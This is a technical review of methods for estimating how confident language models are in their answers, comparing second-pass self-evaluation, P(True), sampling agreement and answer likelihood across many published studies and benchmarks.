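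The confidence number a model writes can vary between runs. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's ratings of the same question and answer in separate runs had a correlation of 0.63. If token probabilities are available, the software can also read how likely the model was to write each number. *ConfTuner* (2025), a training method, does this for the numbers 0 to 100. Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to "90", 0.3 to "80" and 0.1 to "50". It will most often write 90, but the average weighted by probability is 83.

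Matta and colleagues tested both the follow-up number and P(True) on SimpleQA questions with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. Both scores were nearly always close to certainty. Their AUROCs were 0.559 and 0.596, only a little better than chance, compared with 0.825 for agreement among 16 sampled answers.

### BSDetector

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) report the same overconfidence in GPT-3.5-era models, which tended to give values above 90 when asked for a number from 0 to 100. Their method, BSDetector, therefore has the model choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure", which count as 1, 0 and 0.5.

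The model makes this choice twice. Each prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, so it would also work in a fresh session. Both times, the model must write an explanation before it chooses. The second prompt is more insistent and includes a question about whether the model is really sure. If the model chooses "correct" for James Monroe the first time and "I am not sure" the second, the self-reflection score S is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

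BSDetector combines this with a form of sampling agreement. The model answers the original question five more times, with random draws switched on and instructions to reason step by step. The software compares each new answer with the original in two ways. A small separate model estimates the probability that the two answers do not contradict each other, which gives s_i. An exact-match test gives r_i, which is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The agreement score O is the average over the k = 5 new answers, and the final confidence C is a weighted average of O and S:

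$$O = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i\bigr), \qquad C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

Suppose the five new answers are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. If s_i is 1 for Monroe and 0.1 for each of the others, Monroe contributes 1 and each of the others contributes 0.08, so O is (1 + 4 × 0.08)/5 = 0.264. The final confidence is 0.7 × 0.264 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.41. Self-reflection alone would have given 0.75, so the error shows up mainly in the disagreement between samples.

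Chen and Mueller included self-reflection partly to catch wrong answers that a model repeats consistently, but the weights limit how well it can do so. If all five samples give the wrong answer "Monroe" and the model twice labels that answer incorrect, C is still 0.70. A right answer with an agreement score of 0.5 and a perfect self-reflection score would get 0.65, ranking below the repeated wrong answer. Chen and Mueller write that the weight of 0.7 should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-reflection, but in the formula that weight multiplies agreement, so increasing it makes self-reflection count for less.

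The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Self-reflection only | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

Self-reflection alone was useful for mathematics but no better than chance on common-sense questions. BSDetector, which combines the two signals, did best in every case, partly because its prompt included a step-by-step instruction that the plain sampling baseline lacked. Removing that instruction lowered BSDetector's score on GSM8K from 0.951 to 0.837. Self-reflection's usefulness for mathematics also depended heavily on the model. With the older text-davinci-003, self-reflection alone scored only 0.521 on GSM8K.

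### Turning sampled answers into a multiple-choice question

A model that rates one answer at a time can be nearly certain of several answers that exclude one another. Matta and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 answers to each SimpleQA question and grouping those with the same meaning. They averaged the confidence within each group, then added up these averages. Only one group can be right, so the total should be 1. On average, it differed from 1 by 5.1 for written numbers and by 4.1 for P(True), so the confidences typically added up to about 6 and 5, respectively.

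*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate answers in a multiple-choice question. The answer being assessed is the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The software samples eight more answers and, much as BSDetector does, uses a small language-inference model to group those with compatible meanings. One answer from each group becomes an option, followed by "None of the above". For the example, the options might be (A) James Monroe, (B) Thomas Jefferson, (C) John Adams, (D) George Washington and (E) None of the above.

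The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the original answer's letter, with no rescaling. If the model gives 0.15 to A (Monroe) and 0.70 to B, its confidence in Monroe is 0.15, even though the same model might have given Monroe a P(True) of 0.75 if the prompt had listed no alternatives.

Cao and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Each cell gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven models. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and the XSum task is to summarize a news article in one sentence.

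| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.74–0.89 | 0.61–0.80 | 0.56–0.71 |
| Answer likelihood (product) | 0.88–0.90 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, 8 extra samples | 0.82–0.85 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.56–0.71 |
| Multiple choice, 8 extra samples | 0.92–0.94 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.71–0.81 |

The method also needs few samples. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, it beat every rival method for all seven models, using two extra samples to the rivals' sixteen. It was also better calibrated than P(True), with Brier scores on TriviaQA of 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.12 to 0.21. P(True) improved with model size in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' findings. In the Qwen 3 family it got slightly worse, with an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.886 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.876 for the 30-billion one. P(True) also varied between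 families, scoring 0.789 on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 27B and 0.832 with the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

Grouping the answers was essential because, without it, "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Jefferson" would become separate options and split the probability between them. Paraphrases cause the same problem for answer likelihood. On Natural Questions, ungrouped options lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.79, and three of the seven models then did worse than with plain P(True), which includes no alternatives.

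The original answer is normally option A. The order of the options had little effect for most models, but reversing it lowered the AUROC of the two Gemma models by 0.02 on Natural Questions.

The method has a weakness with falsehoods that a model learned in training. If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, all the samples fall into one group, and the only options are "Sydney" and "None of the above". This is essentially P(True) again, and may even be a bad version of it, because Kadavath and colleagues found that their models, including the largest, tended not to choose "none of the above" when it was right. Cao and colleagues did not test the method on TruthfulQA.

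### The design choices

These methods, and others like them, come from a handful of separate decisions. Each option has a reason behind it.

| Choice | Reason for the first option | Reason for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation or fresh session | The model still has any context that the question depends on | The model's earlier assertion can't pull the rating upwards |
| Reasoning trace shown or hidden | A faulty step may be easier to spot than a wrong conclusion | A fluent argument can make a wrong answer look sound, and a long trace costs more to process |
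| First confidence shown or hidden | The model can adjust it after a closer look | The model may just copy it |
| Token probability or written number | It is finely graded, produces few ties and takes a single step | It works without access to probabilities, and users can read it |
| Answer fixed or open to revision | The score refers to the answer that the user receives | The model can repair a mistake it finds |

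If the second pass is a follow-up turn in the same conversation, the model sees everything it wrote earlier, including any first confidence estimate, unless the software removes it. In a fresh session, the model sees only what the experimenter includes. For mathematics problems, Kadavath and colleagues put the whole written solution in the prompt because it was the answer being assessed. BSDetector shows only the proposed answer and has the model write a new explanation.

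Reading confidence from token probabilities can also conflict with letting the model reason first. Basic P(True) uses the probability of the next token, so the model can't reason before it answers. If the model writes an explanation first, the software can still read the probability of its final "True" or "False", but the explanation may have already pushed that probability close to 0 or 1. BSDetector includes an explanation but produces a coarser score. With two questions and three options each, its self-reflection score can take only five values, so many answers tie until the agreement score separates them.

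Keeping the answer fixed makes experiments easier to interpret. Yeom and colleagues kept each answer unchanged while they varied the language of the checking instruction. Changing the language alone shifted ECE by up to 0.04, and accuracy couldn't have contributed because the answers were identical.

### Rating an answer and correcting it

If a model's first answer is "James Monroe", a rating pass keeps that answer and attaches a confidence score, while a correction pass may replace it with "Thomas Jefferson". Rating can't change accuracy, so it is judged by the calibration and discrimination of its scores. A correction pass has to raise accuracy overall, which means it must fix more wrong answers than the number of right answers it changes to wrong ones.

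A prompt that asks the model to revise its answer and rate its confidence at the same time can confuse the two tasks. If the model changes its answer from Monroe to Jefferson and writes "95%", that figure describes Jefferson, and the system still has no score for Monroe. This method could have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than one that only rates the original answer because more of its final answers were right, even if it was no better at recognizing a mistake.

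Ratings can also improve accuracy without any rewriting. Chen and Mueller had a model produce five candidate answers, scored each one with BSDetector and kept the one with the highest score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised accuracy from 47.5% to 69.4% on GSM8K, from 73.5% to 76.0% on TriviaQA and from 72.7% to 73.2% on common-sense questions, at about ten times the computation of a single answer. Much of the gain in mathematics may come from the step-by-step samples behind the agreement score, because a candidate that matches them scores higher. Selection can't help when every candidate is wrong, because the system returns the highest-scoring candidate however low its score.

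## Does a second pass beat the likelihood of the answer?

A second pass is worth its extra inference call only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than the answer likelihood does. The result depends on the questions, the model and, to a surprising extent, how the experimenter computes the likelihood.

### Five small models on two sets of questions

Phalod made the most direct comparison, testing five open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Software scored the text of each option in two ways, by its average log-probability and by its summed log-probability, without the models writing anything. Each method gave its own answer, with that option's rescaled probability as the confidence.

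Suppose one option has two tokens and a summed log-probability of −2, and another has eight tokens and a sum of −6. Summing favours the short option, with a confidence of 0.98. Averaging gives −1 and −0.75, which favours the long option, with a confidence of 0.56.

For the second pass, the software computed P(True) for the answer that averaged likelihood had chosen. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

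| | ARC: averaged | ARC: second pass | ARC: summed | TruthfulQA: averaged | TruthfulQA: second pass | TruthfulQA: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
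| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, the second pass estimated Qwen 7B's confidence much better than either summed or averaged likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it helped the same model much less, and summed likelihood alone did better. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but still miss that a fluent answer is false, though the two question sets differ in too many ways to prove this. The pattern agrees with the experiment by Cho and colleagues, in which P(True) worked well on ordinary questions and poorly on TruthfulQA.

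The second pass made some models' uncertainty estimates worse. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363, well below chance, so its P(True) tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Reversing the order of its scores would give 0.637, better than either form of likelihood, but an engineer would need graded answers to know that the scores should be reversed. Qwen 1.5B's AUROC fell from 0.611 to 0.548, although a prompt that presented the task as an audit gave 0.620.

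DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, got worse on both sets. This is hard to interpret because the model normally reasons at length before it answers, and the test didn't allow that. It got only 28% of ARC-Challenge right, the same as TinyLlama and barely better than guessing among four options. A poor confidence score on nearly random answers is weak evidence of how the model would judge answers it had worked out.

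Phalod resampled the questions to get intervals showing which differences between the second pass and averaged likelihood could be due to chance. The second pass was clearly better in four of the ten combinations of model and question set, and clearly worse in three. Its AUROC was higher than that of summed likelihood in three combinations and lower in seven, including all five on TruthfulQA. There are no intervals for this second comparison, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

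### How many questions can the system answer?

AUROC doesn't directly show how many questions a system can answer at an acceptable error rate. Phalod therefore ranked the answers by confidence and measured how many the system could give before its error rate exceeded 10% or 20%. The results for Qwen 7B, the strongest model, are as follows.

| | Averaged likelihood | Second pass | Summed likelihood |
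|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, at most 10% errors | 0.9% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, at most 20% errors | 2.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| TruthfulQA, at most 10% errors | 0.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% |
| TruthfulQA, at most 20% errors | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% |

On science questions with a strict error limit, the second pass let the system answer noticeably more questions than summed likelihood did. This advantage disappeared at the looser limit. On TruthfulQA, the second pass improved the overall ranking a little, but there were so many confident errors at the top of the ranking that none of the five models could answer even 1% of the questions at a 10% error rate.

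The second pass compares less well with likelihood on AURC, where lower is better, than on AUROC. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen 7B scored 0.143 with the second pass, 0.154 with summed likelihood and 0.364 with averaged likelihood. But summed likelihood beat the second pass for Qwen 1.5B (0.273 against 0.298) and Phi-2 (0.233 against 0.275), although the second pass had the higher AUROC for both. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood also did better for Qwen 7B (0.266 against 0.371).

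The second pass made Qwen 7B's calibration worse on TruthfulQA, as it had on ARC-Challenge. Its ECE rose from 0.123 to 0.351, and this time its Brier score also worsened, from 0.260 to 0.363. For Phi-2, the second pass improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, halving ECE from 0.134 to 0.064.

### Why the choice of baseline decides the verdict

Phalod uses averaged likelihood as its main baseline because it is a common way to compare options of different lengths. For Qwen 7B, a second pass beats this baseline on both sets of questions but does worse than summed likelihood on TruthfulQA. The software computes both likelihoods from the same token probabilities, so including the stronger baseline requires no extra model runs.

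Averaged likelihood was a poor confidence score here, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56 on ARC-Challenge, so almost any informative signal would have beaten it. On TruthfulQA, a small change to the score helped: the gap between the two most probable options, also from the first pass, gave Qwen 1.5B an AUROC of 0.643, higher than its second pass achieved with either prompt.

There is a complication, because the comparison with summed likelihood isn't between two scores for the same answers. Phalod evaluates summed likelihood on the answers that summed likelihood chose, while the second pass judges the answers that averaged likelihood chose. The published figures show that this matters. With summed likelihood, Qwen 7B's error rate on the most confident 80% of ARC-Challenge answers was 23.5%. Even if every one of the remaining answers had been wrong, the overall error rate would have been

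$$0.8 \times 0.235 + 0.2 = 0.388$$

This is still below the 39.8% error rate of averaged likelihood. The same calculation gives the same result for Qwen 1.5B and Phi-2, so summed likelihood must have chosen more right answers than averaged likelihood for all three models, probably by a wider margin than in this worst case. That would explain how summed likelihood could have a lower AUROC than the second pass but a better AURC, since AURC improves with fewer errors as well as better ranking.

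A developer may not care about the difference, since summed likelihood supplies both the answer and the confidence in a single pass. But Phalod didn't run P(True) on the answers that summed likelihood chooses, so the results don't show whether a second pass would also improve on summed likelihood for those answers.

The large gain on ARC-Challenge may also be partly due to how the models answered. Scoring the text of each option can select an answer that the model wouldn't have given if it had written a letter. A second pass should catch such mistakes fairly easily, so the gain could be smaller with a better answering method. The models are small and old by current standards, and judging an answer chosen from a list of options is easier than judging a free-form answer. Phalod also didn't compare the second pass with repeated sampling, or with newer one-pass scores such as the first-token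 confidence in *The First Token Knows* (2026).

### The text before the answer matters too

Even with one formula for likelihood, the result depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed this with five open models and four sets of questions, including TruthfulQA. Each model first gave a short answer and a stated probability. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalized likelihood after each of several prompts.

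Computing the answer's likelihood given only the bare question yielded an average AUROC of 0.568, far below the 0.702 for stated confidence. Using the prompt that had produced the answer raised the likelihood's average AUROC to 0.757, above that of stated confidence, with an increase in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of this gain came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC to about 0.72 when added to the bare question without any mention of confidence.

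These results concern confidence stated in the same response as the answer, so they don't directly test a second pass. A second pass would be compared with the same baseline, though, and an AUROC of 0.65 would clearly beat 0.568 but fall well short of 0.757. Phalod's likelihoods come from a plain prompt that lists the options but gives no instructions, so they may be weaker than necessary. The fairest baseline seems to be the likelihood the model assigned to the answer when generating it, since a real system would already have that figure.

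A baseline can also look stronger than it is if the grader has the same bias towards short answers. Santilli and colleagues suspect this is why likelihood ranked high in an earlier benchmark.

### The second pass can be misread

An error in the software that computes P(True) can make a useful second pass look worthless. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the default version in lm-polygraph, a widely used library of uncertainty scores. Its prompt labels the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", but the software reads the probability that the next token is "True", which is not what the tested models were about to write.

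Guo and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, without reasoning, on 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On TriviaQA, the next token was nearly always the start of "True" or "False". On MMLU, the prompt quoted an exam question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models often began to answer that question instead. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the most probable next token was C or D on 215 of the 500 items, though neither letter was an option in the true-or-false question. On these MMLU items, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in ten billion or less.

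The library's score was no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on TriviaQA. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" at the same position raised the average AUROC to 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA. Starting the model's reply with a few fixed words and then comparing "A" with "B" gave 0.632 and 0.868. Without the division, the score failed here because other tokens had nearly all of the probability.

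On TriviaQA, P(True) with either repair beat all fourteen of the library's default scores that need only one answer. This is one of the better results for a second pass on open questions, but it conflicts with the experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which likelihood generally did better than P(True) on the same dataset. The models and prompts differ, so neither result settles which score is better for trivia. The finding is still a reason to check which tokens the software read when a study reports a negative result for P(True), particularly if the result came from lm-polygraph, which enables the score in 23 of its 30 ready-made configurations.

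### Free answers on TruthfulQA

Multiple-choice tests don't cover the case that matters most to users, where the model writes its own answer. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested this case on TruthfulQA with two models that are now long out of date, Google's PaLM-2 Large and OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled four answers to each question and removed duplicates. For each scoring method, they then selected the highest-rated answer and used its rating as the confidence. A version of GPT-3 tuned on human judgements graded the answers for truthfulness.

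In the second pass, the model judged whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and the probability of "Yes" was the confidence score. This score differs slightly from P(True), since an answer can be correct but uninformative.

| | PaLM-2: accuracy | PaLM-2: AUROC | GPT-3: accuracy | GPT-3: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed likelihood | 48% | 0.398 | 67% | 0.405 |
| Averaged likelihood | 53% | 0.501 | 67% | 0.421 |
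| Second pass | 59% | 0.738 | 68% | 0.485 |

For PaLM-2, the second pass turned a ranking no better than chance into a fairly useful one, and it selected better answers. GPT-3's AUROC also rose, but only to 0.485, which is still too low to help decide which answers to withhold. The best variant for GPT-3 reached only 0.517. The method's results on the same questions thus differed greatly between models, as they later did for Phalod.

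Summed likelihood was the weakest score here, but it was the best for Qwen 7B in Phalod's multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Free answers vary more in length and wording, and both kinds of variation distort summed likelihood. A developer therefore can't assume that the strongest baseline on a multiple-choice test will also be the strongest for free answers. As in Phalod's study, the scores in the table cover partly different sets of answers.

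Two of the other methods in the study did score identical answers, because both had the model choose among its sampled answers by letter. Both therefore had an accuracy of 58% with PaLM-2. Using the log-probability of the chosen letter as the confidence gave an AUROC of 0.532, while a separate yes-or-no judgement of the chosen answer gave 0.738. The letter's probability depends on which alternatives are in the list, and two correct answers split the probability between them. Adding "None of the above" to the list and subtracting its probability from the probability of "Yes" raised the AUROC to 0.753, the highest for PaLM-2.

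Ren and colleagues also had PaLM-2 criticize and rewrite its answers before the second pass. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, but the yes-or-no judgement became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.738 to 0.706. On summaries of Reddit posts, the second pass scored 0.523 and the averaged likelihood scored 0.532, so the gain on TruthfulQA didn't carry over to a task without clear right and wrong answers.

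### What the study of 80 models measured

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of stated confidence with likelihood, but it doesn't test a second pass. It covers 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single prompt asked each model to write a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to express any doubt in its wording. That one response was scored by its average token probability, its stated confidence and how much its wording hedged. A separate Llama 4 model rated the hedging after the software had removed the stated number.

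Hedging did best on average, beating the next best method by roughly 10% in both AUROC and calibration error. But results differed greatly between models, as these AUROCs show.

| | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 84% | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |
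| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |

The high score for hedging with the smallest model is misleading. Tao and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the instructions, and that the rating model treated these responses, many of which were wrong, as uncertain. The rating therefore reflected failure to follow the format as well as doubt. The software also discarded 17% of responses on average because it couldn't extract an answer or a confidence.

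For GPT-4.1, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability did, but token probability was better for six of the eight Qwen3 reasoning models. The definition of likelihood matters here too, because token probability was averaged over the whole response, including the explanation. A model can assign high probability to the words in its explanation and low probability to its answer, or the reverse. All three methods separated right from wrong answers better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history, a contrast similar to the one between ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

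### How P(True) inherits the fault it is meant to correct

People turn to a second pass partly because token probabilities are often overconfident. But P(True) is also a token probability from the same model, so it may have the same problem. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* tested P(True) and a written confidence, both requested after the answer, on 685,000 responses from 12 tuned models to science and mathematics questions. The average response length ranged from about 290 to 2,400 tokens, depending on the question set.

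Many models' P(True) scores clustered near 1.0 and had no meaningful relation to accuracy in the calibration plots. The confidence scores that models wrote out also clustered at the high end, though OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. Only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated.

A separate experiment in the study points to the cause. It measured the probability that models assigned to each letter when answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Models with only the first stage of training spread their probability over the options, while many tuned models put nearly all of it on one letter, whether or not it was correct, an effect termed polarization in the study. A tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on "B" as an answer is likely to put nearly all of it on "True" when it judges that answer. Among reasoning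 models, the effect varied by developer. It appeared in gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models kept their probabilities more spread out. The suspected reason is a difference in training, but the study couldn't test this.

P(True) is a logistic function of the raw score for "True" minus the raw score for "False", so it collapses toward 1 as that gap grows. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 8 gives 0.9997, and a gap of 12 gives 0.999994. Once tuning has made the gaps this large, a system that accepts every answer with a P(True) above 0.9 will accept nearly all of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) can still look respectable, because a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives a P(True) near 1 has an ECE of only about 0.10.

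The study's further claim that a polarized model has lost the signal altogether, so that rescaling can't restore it, seems too strong in general. If the gap between the raw scores tends to be 12 for right answers and 8 for wrong ones, the gap can still be used to rank them, even though both probabilities round to 1.00. The study's calibration plots would put both answers in the same bin, and it didn't use AUROC as a criterion. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, yet their ratio still ranked trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.86.

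Tao and colleagues report that tuning improved all their confidence measures in the Qwen3 family. But in their per-model figures for token probability, calibration error was worse after tuning at all six sizes for which they tested an untuned version, while AUROC was better at five of them. Tuning appears to have distorted the scale of the probabilities but improved their order.

In other cases, such as the near-certain P(True) scores that Matta and colleagues found on SimpleQA, the scores no longer rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and rescaling cannot restore the ranking. A learned falsehood can cause this even without polarization, because the association that makes a model answer "Sydney" also makes it more likely to judge that answer "True".

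Larger models can also fail to recognize their own wrong answers. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), a study of Indian riddles in several languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of the riddles and then judged each of its answers correct or incorrect. It confirmed every right answer but rejected only 4.3% of the wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.52. Discarding the answers it rejected would have raised accuracy from 39% to about 40%.

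## Does asking separately beat asking in the same response?

Phalod compared a second pass with the answer likelihood, so the gains could have come from the second pass or just from asking the model about its confidence. To separate the two, a study also has to measure the confidence a model states in the same response as its answer.

Asking for confidence in the same response is similar to asking in a second call, because most same-response prompts have the model write its answer first. The model therefore already has the finished answer in its context when it states its confidence. A second call changes only the text around that answer, so any advantage must come from this change or from the two prompts producing different answers.

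### One turn or two in 2023

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this comparison on gpt-3.5-turbo, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all of TruthfulQA. In the one-turn version, the model gave its best guess and a probability together. In the two-turn version, it gave only its guess, then gave the probability that the guess was correct in reply to a second message. They also ran both versions with two and four guesses, each with a probability, and took the guess with the highest probability as the answer. The table gives the ECE.

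| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Label probability" (ten samples) | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess, same response | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two guesses, same response | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Two guesses, second turn | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| Four guesses, same response | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
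| Four guesses, second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

The second turn made calibration worse in seven of the nine comparisons, and the two exceptions were tiny. The number of guesses mattered much more. On TruthfulQA, asking gpt-3.5-turbo for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE from 0.389 to 0.203 in one turn and from 0.431 to 0.270 in two. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where considering alternatives first makes people less overconfident. It also lowered the ECE in a single response for GPT-4 (0.350 to 0.198) and Claude 2 (0.345 to 0.274), but they tried the second turn only on gpt-3.5-turbo. The two-turn results with several guesses are harder to interpret because the printed template for the first turn still includes a line for a probability, so the model may have written one early.

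Tian and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from most of the models, so they drew ten answers and used the share that matched the most common one as the "label probability." Despite its name, this measures agreement among samples rather than the likelihood of the answer. Their well-known conclusion that stated confidence is better calibrated than the model's own probabilities therefore strictly means that it is better calibrated than agreement among ten samples.

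They also report an "AUC", which here means the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (roughly one minus the AURC), not AUROC. It rises when a model gets more answers right or when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.545 when the model gave one guess and its confidence in the same response, and 0.455 when it gave four guesses. Asking for four guesses nearly halved the calibration error, but it also lowered accuracy, made the confidence less useful for choosing which questions to answer, or both.

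The one result in favour of the second turn is its lower Brier score on TruthfulQA after temperature scaling, with one guess (0.282 against 0.322), two (0.224 against 0.252) and four (0.246 against 0.284). On the other two sets it was level or slightly worse. The second turn may bring out some doubt about misconceptions, but always answering 50% would score 0.25, and most of these scores are worse than that or barely better. The answers also differed between versions, so accuracy could explain part of the gap. Finally, gpt-3.5-turbo graded the TruthfulQA answers against the reference answers, which is not ideal when it also supplied the confidence.

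### A fresh session

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a stronger form of separation, self-probing in a fresh session. They reasoned that people find others' mistakes more easily than their own.

In the baseline, models gave a confidence score with the answer, and most scores were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Over eight sets of questions on arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects, GPT-4 had an average AUROC of 0.627 and GPT-3.5 had 0.551. Xiong and colleagues then compared five prompts on five of these sets. Self-probing gave the steadiest improvement on GPT-4, but on GPT-3.5 the best prompt was the one that asks for several guesses in a single response. No prompt was best in every case, and AUROC stayed fairly close to chance with all of them.

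Calibration improved more than ranking did, partly because better prompts raised accuracy towards the confidence the models were already stating. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, although identical confidence scores provide no way to rank the answers.

Self-probing doesn't isolate the effect of the second step either, because the prompt also has the model analyse the answer and give its reasons before stating its confidence. The gain on GPT-4 could come from the fresh session, the reasoning or both. Sampling more answers had a clearer effect on how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On GPT-3.5, agreement among five step-by-step answers had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for the confidence stated with one such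 answer.

### Lower confidence is not better ranking

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent comparison. Its benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 factual questions about prizes, political offices, regions, rivers, languages and types of number. This table shows results for the quarter of the questions that have exactly one right answer. Likelihood in the table is length-normalized.

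| | Mean confidence, same response | Mean confidence, asked afterwards | AUROC, same response | AUROC, asked afterwards | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.8% | 63.6% | 0.584 | 0.665 | 0.729 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 37.7% | 0.566 | 0.676 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.9% | 84.9% | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 72.8% | 0.628 | 0.724 | 0.790 | 0.792 |
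| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.4% | 77.5% | 0.691 | 0.670 | 0.782 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.7% | 73.7% | 0.583 | 0.692 | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.0% of the time. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 46.8 points when it gave its answer and confidence in the same response, and by 15.6 points when it was asked for its confidence afterwards, a two-thirds reduction. On these averages alone, the second pass seems to have mostly fixed the overconfidence.

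Asking separately raised the AUROC from 0.584 to 0.665, so the second pass added some information. The gain is modest, and the stated confidence still has a much lower AUROC than the likelihood. Lowering the average confidence didn't require a second call, since multiplying every same-response number by 0.67 would have lowered it just as far without changing the AUROC.

The other models confirm that lowering confidence and improving ranking are separate effects. Average confidence fell in all six models, but Qwen2.5 14B ranked its answers slightly worse. Confidence fell by 58 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 21 for Qwen2.5 7B, yet AUROC rose equally for both. Asking afterwards still improved ranking in five of the six models, which is the best evidence here that a separate question helps. In the second pass, reading the probability of "True" worked better than having the model write a number,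 and for the two largest Qwen models it worked about as well as likelihood.

Some of the drop in confidence may come from wording. The same-response prompt describes the model as a knowledgeable assistant, while the later prompt describes it as a calibrated evaluator and asks how confident "the model" should be. Wang and colleagues didn't try the evaluator wording in a single response, so their results don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of a second call.

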